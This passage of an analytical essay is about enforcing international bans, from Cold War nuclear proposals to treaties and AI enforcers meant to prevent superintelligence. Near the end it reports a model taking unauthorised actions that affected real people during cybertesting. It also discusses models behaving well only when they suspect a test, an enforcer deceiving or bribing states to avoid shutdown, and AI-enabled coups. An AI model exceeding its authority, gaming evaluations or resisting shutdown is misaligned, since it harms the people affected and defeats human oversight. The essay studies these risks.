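Schelling thought nuclear weapons were the easiest way to give the force enough power, but he doubted that it could credibly threaten to use them. A country might rather surrender to an invader than have the force defend it with nuclear weapons on its own soil. If inspectors couldn't be sure of finding every hidden bomb, the large powers would probably keep a few. The force would then be one of several nuclear powers instead of having the monopoly its designers wanted.

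Without nuclear weapons, the force's effectiveness might depend on where it was stationed. The 1965 article cites Schelling's idea of stationing troops inside the larger industrial countries, which it describes as far more practical than Clark and Sohn's plan to put them on islands. A force inside those countries could act sooner and with fewer troops. Troops near a factory, for example, could occupy it within hours of the first sign of rearmament. But the host government could surround and capture them more easily than if they were on islands, and the people living near their bases would have to accept a foreign army that existed partly to fight their own country.

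Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, doubted that it made sense to compare an international force with police. Police in a stable country face scattered offenders who are far weaker than the rest of society, and most people accept the laws being enforced. An international force might face a state with a large share of the world's power, in a dispute over what the rules should be, and some of the force's soldiers might sympathise with that state. Hoffmann cited a similar point in *Erewhon or Lilliput?* (1963), that even a world government would have to treat a rebellious group as governments treat minorities rather than as they treat individual criminals.

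Hoffmann also doubted that states could unite against a great power with weapons of mass destruction. Before nuclear weapons, other countries could combine against an offender, and their greater total strength would usually prevail. A country able to inflict unacceptable damage on each of them has much less to fear from their combined strength. Politics would make such a coalition even harder to assemble. Hoffmann found it hard to imagine, for example, the United States backing collective action against one of its own allies. He didn't expect states to agree to ambitious controls until the Cold War was ending. In the meantime he preferred informal restraints, partly because breaking an explicit rule is more likely to cause a crisis.

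Bloomfield (1963), in *International Force in a Disarming—but Revolutionary—World*, warned that a force designed to counter a deliberate violation by a superpower might be of little use in a civil war stirred up by outsiders, or when a small country's government collapsed. Similarly, an enforcer designed to deter governments from making a pathogen could be of little use against a group making one in a country that no government controlled.

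### The race to rearm

Schelling (2009) returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, after former American officials revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. He argued that countries can give up their bombs but not the knowledge of how to make them. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but a country that had already made them might need only weeks. Enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer compartment, so a government could easily hide some from inspectors. Schelling thought responsible governments would do so because they would expect others to.

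At the first sign of a major war, all these governments would race to rearm. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to do so unless they stopped rearming. Schelling therefore expected a dozen or more countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament, with targets chosen in advance and regular drills, and wrote that every crisis "would be a nuclear crisis."

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that Schelling greatly overestimated what a few bombs can do. They can destroy cities, but wars usually end when one side's armies face defeat, and a handful of bombs can't defeat large armies. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could plausibly hide enough material. He argued that the great powers would have disarmed only after settling their worst disputes and setting up a reliable way to answer violations with conventional forces,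 so they would be less tempted to rearm and less afraid that others might.

The American atomic monopoly supports part of Bollfrass's reply, since it didn't let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union. Schelling's argument, however, requires only that governments fear being the last to have bombs, not that bombs win wars. Bollfrass answers that fear by assuming a swift and reliable conventional response, but earlier planners had failed to create an enforcer that could provide one. Such an enforcer would have to stop a state within the few weeks the state needs to build a bomb. Even with ten times the state's strength, it might fail if its forces took two months to arrive.

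### Designs against superintelligence

Recent plans for AI return to the idea of a ban backed by inspectors and force. They leave enforcement mainly to states, unlike schemes in which AIs would negotiate and enforce a settlement themselves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published two closely related drafts. The more recent, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead through a joint council. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored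 site.

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause with China, but no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. They believe a determined coalition led by the two countries could bring in all other developers or suppress their work, using sanctions and export controls and, if necessary, disrupting their projects. Epoch AI estimates that the two countries have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022, which would give them 4.6 times as much as everyone else combined.

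Control of the supply chain could widen that margin. MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Since existing chips wear out and become obsolete, outsiders would gradually fall further behind. The coalition could shrink their computing power much as Clark and Sohn wanted the UN to shrink national armies, but it wouldn't need their consent.

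A coalition that owned nearly all the world's chips could still fail to enforce the limit if it lost track of a small number of chips. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. If someone secretly networked 1,600 of them, at a cost of about $50 million, they would reach that total in about a week, or perhaps two or three weeks at the efficiency of real training runs. Those 1,600 chips are less than 1% of even the lowest estimate of the number that smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

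Better software would reduce the number of chips an evader needs. If software keeps improving fourfold a year, then after two years a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take a sixteenth as many. Sixteen permitted chips could train it in about a month and a half at full speed. The ban therefore has to cover research on algorithms as well as large training runs, although a discovery can be much easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025 but acknowledged that further progress could weaken it.

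The two leaders would have no such margin over each other, because each could use nuclear weapons to answer an attack, however large the American lead in compute. The agreement lets each use its intelligence services to check on the other. If one broke the agreement, the other could resume its own programme or sabotage its rival's, but the coalition would have lost the unity that made it strong.

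MIRI's other draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would create an agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The council could order an inspection of a suspected site with eight votes, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

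The agency would have no army. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, any member state could take "protective actions" as a last resort, from sabotage by hackers to bombing the hardware. The council would review the action afterwards but would not have to approve it in advance. The attacker could not annex territory or overthrow the government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, and it could still be a target of protective actions after it left.

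The draft goes further than Baruch, who wanted to stop a guilty state from vetoing its punishment. It would let a single state act before anyone had voted. This makes punishment more likely but doesn't make the punisher stronger. Every member would have the right to attack, but few could destroy a defended data centre in a large country. A nuclear-armed state that never joined would also have made no promise not to retaliate.

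A related proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would let advanced AI development continue under joint control. An international organisation would keep most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure sites, and could stop a dangerous project by cutting off its access to chips and models. Each member state could monitor the organisation and help halt it, through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, an attack. The organisation would be far stronger than any outsider but, by design, would have no advantage over its own members.

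The number of states that must agree to shut it down is then critical. Suppose there are 20 members, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of trying to use the off-switch without good reason, perhaps by mistake or to extract a concession. A needless shutdown would occur in about 33% of years if any one member could stop the system, but in less than 1% if three had to act together. Under that second rule, though, if the organisation did go wrong, it could keep running by deceiving or bribing 18 of the 20.

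## Whether a smaller margin with consent is safer than dominance

Members need the power to shut down their own enforcer because its goals might be wrong, it might make a disastrous mistake, or a few people might take control of it. *AI-enabled coups* explains why such takeovers get easier as AI replaces human staff. Even dictators depend on other people to stay in power, but an AI workforce could be loyal to one leader alone. It could also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to its most dangerous abilities. The most concerning systems surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and computer attacks, and an enforcer would probably need all three skills.

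If the states together can still defeat a faulty enforcer, they can limit the harm it does. Consent also lowers the force the enforcer needs, so there may be a margin large enough for it to beat any group of states likely to defect, but small enough that all the states together could beat it.

### The ten states at 50% and at 91%

In the example of ten equal states, an enforcer with 50% of all usable power is as strong as the ten combined, and one with 91% is ten times as strong. The table shows both enforcers' prospects at a decisiveness of m = 2.

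| Outcome | Enforcer has 50% | Enforcer has 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer beats one defector, others neutral | 99% | 99.99% |
| Enforcer beats three defectors, others neutral | 92% | 99.9% |
| Enforcer beats three defectors with the other seven's help | 97% | 99.9% |
| All ten states beat a faulty enforcer | 50% | 1% |
| Seven states beat a faulty enforcer, others neutral | 33% | 0.5% |

With seven states helping, dominance cuts the risk of losing to three defectors by about 3 percentage points, but it also cuts the states' chance of stopping a faulty enforcer by 49 points. Suppose the two failures are equally bad and there is a 50% chance that three states will defect together. Dominance is then better only if the chance of the enforcer going wrong is below about 3%. If the other seven states would stay neutral, that threshold rises to about 8%, so consent makes dominance harder to justify.

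A 50% chance of stopping a faulty enforcer is still a poor safeguard. For the ten states to have a 90% chance at this decisiveness, the enforcer's share can't exceed 25%. An enforcer that small has only a 92% chance against one defector if it fights alone, but a 99.3% chance if the other nine states help. With their help, it can therefore meet both requirements, which no enforcer fighting alone could do at m = 2, whatever its share.

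Nine states acting together would have a 98.8% chance of defeating the tenth without any enforcer, so an enforcer would add little force. It would be useful mainly for finding defectors and for giving the nine enough confidence in one another to act. They might still fail to act, as the countries with troops on standby for the UN did over Rwanda.

### Getting the states to act together

The states also have to unite against a faulty enforcer. If each of the ten has an independent 80% chance of joining the fight, their chance of beating an enforcer with half of all power falls from 50% to 39%. If each has only a 50% chance of joining, it falls to 20%.

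The political scientist Barry Weingast wrote in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. In his later model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, and can rob one group and share the proceeds with the other. Both groups would be safe if both resisted whenever the ruler abused either one, but a group loses something by resisting, and resistance fails unless both take part.

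An enforcer could exploit the ten states in the same way. Suppose it takes 3 from one state at a time, and each state would lose 1 by joining a successful revolt. Each time, the other nine avoid that loss by doing nothing. Once the enforcer has robbed all ten, each has lost 3. If they had revolted together at the start, each would have lost only 1.

Weingast's remedy was a constitution that set clear limits on the ruler. Each group could then predict when the other would resist, even though the citizens were no stronger than before. For an enforcer, a rule such as "no attack without the council's written approval" would work better than a ban on excessive force, because ten governments could quickly agree on whether the enforcer had broken it. The rule would help less if the enforcer could forge the approval or control what the governments knew.

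### Where a smaller margin can fail

A smaller margin may not be enough if a single defector can cause a catastrophe. Extra force doesn't help against groups the enforcer can't find, but a dominant enforcer might be able to send inspectors where a weaker one would need permission. If 100 of the 1,000 actors in the earlier example are in a state that refuses inspection, the remaining risk is still about 10% a year even if the enforcer stops everyone elsewhere.

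An enforcer with 50% already has a 99% chance of beating a lone state in an ordinary fight. It would need dominance mainly if the state had a second-strike capability, and dominance would then help only if it could remove that capability. Nine states could instead cut the tenth off from DNA suppliers and chips, though that might not stop a group that already had what it needed.

The margin may also change over time. An enforcer that starts with a 25% share and doubles its strength relative to the states every year will match all ten combined after 19 months, and be ten times as strong as them in less than five years. It could also fall behind if states found a cheap weapon it couldn't counter. The agreement therefore needs a way to remeasure and correct the shares while the states can still make the enforcer give up power.

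States that help at first may later withdraw. If the seven loyal states became neutral, the chance of an enforcer with 25% against three defectors would fall from 92% to 55%. A state that supplied essential troops or electricity could threaten to withdraw them unless the enforcer ignored that state's violations. Spreading those supplies among several states weakens this threat but also makes a legitimate shutdown harder to organise.

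Near-equality may also make war more likely. Suppose an enforcer and a coalition of all the states dispute something worth 100, each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever won, and both think they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects a net 55 from fighting, or 110 between them, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. If the enforcer had 91% of the power and correctly expected to win 99% of the time, the same deadlock would arise only if the states thought they had more than a 31% chance. Dominance therefore makes war from overconfidence less likely. But an enforcer with 50% is equal only to a coalition of everyone, which is much harder to assemble than a single rival's army. It would also risk a preventive attack while growing from 50% to 91%.

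### The case for dominance

Supporters of dominance think that spreading very capable AI widely is more dangerous than concentrating it. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, someone who gained a small lead might win before anyone else could respond. The world would need a defence ready against every new weapon, because a single gap could allow a disaster. Closing the gaps might take detailed surveillance of factories and computers everywhere, which would concentrate power again.

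Opponents reply that everyone else's technology improves too. Another AI might find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down a murderer's drone. This reply is much stronger for drones than for pathogens, because vaccines are slow to make.

A more unusual argument, made in 2026, is that secure power improves the person who holds it. Past rulers risked death if they lost power, so they had reason to treat rivals brutally. They also needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers hid bad news out of fear, which contributed to famines. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have none of these problems. Such a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no expense, and most people wish others well more than they wish them harm. Over decades or centuries of safety, with an honest AI to consult, an ordinary ruler would probably become kinder.

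The argument's author puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%. The remaining risk comes mainly from someone exceptionally cruel gaining control, which the author thinks is 1% to 10% likely. The author calls these figures very uncertain and thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person. The author would rather slow down AI development than take the risk.

If secure power does improve people, a smaller margin has another disadvantage. People running an enforcer that others could overthrow would have enemies to fear, and might become more suspicious and repressive than people running one that nobody could challenge.

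King Leopold II governed Belgium under a constitution, while his private regime in the Congo caused death and suffering on an enormous scale. Critics point out that only the Belgians could hold him to account. Defenders answer that Leopold wanted Congolese rubber, while a ruler with robots would need nothing from anyone. But rulers have also driven out people whose labour they didn't need, as the United States did with Native Americans whose land it wanted. Critics also doubt that a ruler would choose an AI that disagreed with them, and expect comfort to produce complacency at least as often as moral growth.

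There is no direct evidence either way, since nobody has ever held power so securely. The author's range of 1% to 10% includes values below and above both the 3% and 8% thresholds in the ten-state example, so it doesn't settle the question. The range also assumes that the AI obeys its ruler. If the AI's goals are wrong, the risk is higher, and there is no reason to think that being secure would make an AI kinder, because the argument that it makes rulers kinder relies on human instincts.

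### Power that is never abused

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a dominant enforcer even if it never did anything wrong. In his theory, one person dominates another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not they ever do. The slave of a kind master is still unfree, because the master's kindness could end at any time and the slave would have no recourse. By this standard, an enforcer with 91% of all power would dominate the ten states even if it enforced only the pathogen ban for a century, and a 99% chance of good treatment wouldn't change that.

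Pettit doesn't count interference as domination if the people subject to it effectively control it. An enforcer that raids laboratories therefore need not dominate states if they can change its rules and stop it if it breaks them. Someone who cares only about results may not accept avoiding domination as a separate reason for a smaller margin. It still matters in practice, because governments that share Pettit's view will resist a dominant enforcer however well it behaves.

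The philosopher Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet, since enough citizens could always join together to overpower any one of them. Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, and that people who could combine but haven't are not yet an agent. But states that prepare to stop a faulty enforcer have to organise, and nine organised states could also dominate the tenth. The agreement would have to limit what the states could do together as well as what the enforcer could do.

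### When AIs negotiate the settlement

States may eventually ask AI systems to negotiate agreements as well as enforce them. One proposal from 2026 would use AI to overcome the commitment problem that keeps rivals from trusting each other's promises. Suppose two blocs dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is worth 50 to the stronger bloc and 30 to the weaker, so both gain from any deal that gives the stronger between 50 and 70. Even if the prize could not be divided, both would prefer a lottery with 60:40 odds to a war with the same odds.

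The AIs would work out such a deal, and the blocs would hand their weapons to an AI enforcer built to keep it. The blocs' AI systems could jointly train the enforcer, inspect its internal files and share custody of them to make sure that neither side had tampered with it. These checks would only need to be good enough for each side to think the deal is better than the alternative. Leaders might trust the result because they already relied on AI to run their armies and economies. Small agreements would probably lead to larger ones until the enforcer permanently held all hard power.

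The plan could fail if governments forbade their AIs to bargain, or if every method of checking an AI depended on another unchecked AI. The parties might also run out of time. Faster progress increases both the benefit of a deal and the temptation to attack first. Nobody knows whether AI will improve negotiation quickly enough to keep up.

If the plan succeeded, the powerful would all have agreed to it, but others might not have. A country too weak to affect the war between the two blocs could get nothing. If the AIs were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, the leaders could divide the world among themselves and have the enforcer uphold the division forever.

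Founding consent is agreement to set up an enforcer. Continuing consent also requires that the parties can later withdraw that agreement and that their withdrawal takes effect. The American states gave founding consent to a federal government, but when eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, that government brought them back by force. The European Union gives its members a legal right to leave, which Britain used in 2020, and the Union has no army that could stop them.

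Ten states with 10% of all power each could create either of the enforcers in the table. The enforcer would hold 50% if each state handed over half its power, and 91% if each handed over ten-elevenths. The states might consent just as freely in both cases, but in the second they would have almost no way to withdraw their consent later, and their grandchildren would never have given theirs. For consent to continue, the states have to keep either something the enforcer needs or enough power to stop the enforcer.

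### Why the strong might bind themselves

A state that is building an enforcer on its own could accept limits while it is still strong enough to refuse them. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that the winners of great wars have done this to make their advantages last. After 1945, the United States tied itself to alliances and institutions that gave weaker countries a say. Those countries had less reason to fear domination or abandonment, so they were more willing to accept American leadership. In return, the United States got an order that could outlast its lead.

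Ikenberry thought democracies were better at committing credibly to restraint because other countries can observe their debates and try to influence them. Sceptics reply that institutions restrain a powerful state only while it chooses to respect them, as the invasion of Iraq without the Security Council's approval suggests. American restraint also depended on the expectation that the country's lead would shrink. An enforcer that expected its margin to grow forever would not have that reason to restrain itself.

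Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that the builders of a dominant enforcer would also face. The power shift problem is that a penalty that matters to a state now may be trivial once the state has become far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that leaders may sincerely intend restraint but be replaced or change their minds once domination becomes possible. They also compare four kinds of costly signal a state could use to show its good intentions.

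| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | The penalty may be much smaller than the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research to make AI follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | An aggressive state would pay too |
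| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may have to be enormous |

If domination is worth 1,000 to an aggressive state, and it would lose 100 in reputation by breaking a pledge, it will make the pledge, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. Sunk and instalment costs work even less well, because the state bears them whether or not it keeps its word. An aggressive state also gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it has at least as much reason to bear these costs.

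A third party could hold assets that the state would lose by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips kept in another country, which the state would operate remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the state attacked anyone. But a deposit worth 10% of the state's economy would be worth only 1% of it after the economy grew tenfold, unless the state kept adding to the deposit. A dominant state might also seize the chips during its attack.

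Partial reassurance can prevent a war. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked because war was worth 30 to it and waiting was worth at most 14.5. If the rising state promised it half of the later prize, the declining state would wait as long as it thought there was at least a 38% chance that the promise would hold. Patell and Guest similarly expect restraint to be much easier when rivals aren't sure that dominance is possible or that the leader wants to abuse it. They suggest combining several weak measures, such as diplomacy, laws that give Congress more control over a first strike, and rules in AI systems that require respect for other countries' sovereignty.

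### Making domination impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option to dominate rather than deter anyone from using it. A state could build AI that could not design certain weapons, or that refused to. Rivals would have to confirm this for every system they knew about, and confirm that there were no secret systems. Useful research might still produce a weapon by accident. A restricted AI might also help build an unrestricted successor, so the guarantee would have to pass from each generation to the next. But a guarantee that nobody could remove would also be impossible to correct if it contained a mistake.

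Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that work only in response to an attack, which they call active shields. These shields would reassure other states only if they made up most of the arsenal and nobody could trick them into misidentifying the attacker. They are also poorly suited to an enforcer, which may have to raid a laboratory before anyone uses the pathogen. A geographical limit is simpler, since the weapon only has to detect its own location. Such a limit could keep the enforcer's drones out of a capital city, though it would also protect a laboratory hidden there.

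Another option is to disable the enforcer automatically if it breaks a rule, for example by cutting off its electricity. Patell and Guest compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which restored UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Cutting off electricity wouldn't need the same cooperation from other countries, but a false alarm could disable the enforcer when it was needed.

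In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building the limits into AI chips. Each chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could prove what the chip had computed or block forbidden work. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply a processor, and the chip would run only if both gave the same answer. The technology isn't ready, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it may take several years to develop.

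A balance-of-power guarantee would use such hardware to keep any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping training runs or giving each bloc a veto over large ones. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leading state pull ahead but stop it from developing weapons that threatened others' survival. The leading state would prefer the second, but Aarne and Petrie point out that states falling behind may prefer the first, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared they might be too weak to demand new limits. Monitoring a whole country's research for such weapons would also be far harder than counting chips.

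An enforcer's chips could give states a lasting say over it by rejecting new rules unless all or most states had signed them. This would stop the enforcer's operators from quietly expanding its powers, but it would also let a few states block the repair of a bad rule. The founding agreement could then permanently bind people who no longer agreed with it. Permits that expired unless enough states renewed them would require continuing consent, but would bring back the problem of choosing how many states must agree to a shutdown.

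A state that cheated could use this protection against the others. If it secretly found a way round the rules and then refused to sign a repair, it would be the only state not bound by them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies behaviour may be more stable, because the other states could stop complying as soon as they noticed a violation.

They also estimate when states would keep such an agreement. If winning an AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives a 75% chance of winning, then a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to deter defection. The exact threshold is 11% if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, and lower if catastrophe is worse than losing. But if a state valued victory at ten times the existing balance, the perceived risk would have to exceed 87%, so hardware guarantees work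 best among governments that don't badly want to dominate.

Inspectors could also miss altered chips. If they closely examined one in 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. A 99% chance would require examining about one in 217. Someone who wanted to steal a powerful model might need to alter only one chip, which random checks at these rates would almost certainly miss.

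### How far anyone can check an AI's goals

A dominant enforcer would be easier to accept if people could establish that its goals were right. Current evidence falls far short of that. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 43 test runs in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off its security safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. The runs show that a model with a narrow task can exceed its authority, though not how often an enforcer would.

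Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developers intended. The company bases this on its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour, but says each makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each source of evidence alone cut the odds of misalignment to a quarter. Four independent sources would cut them to 1/256 of their original level, but four that all failed for the same reason would cut them only to a quarter. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine several of these sources at once, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may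 be more aware of tests than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

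That reassurance wouldn't extend to a dominant enforcer, which must be able to defeat all the states combined. The review doesn't justify putting the chance of a faulty enforcer below the 3% threshold in the ten-state example. It is also weak evidence that the chance is high, since the reviewers were judging whether Anthropic had proved its case.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, which could make later reviews more informative.

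Outsiders may still have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research and not the models' goals, reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Ten rival states that wanted to check an enforcer would face the same conflict, because the details that would show them whether it was safe could also help them build their own.
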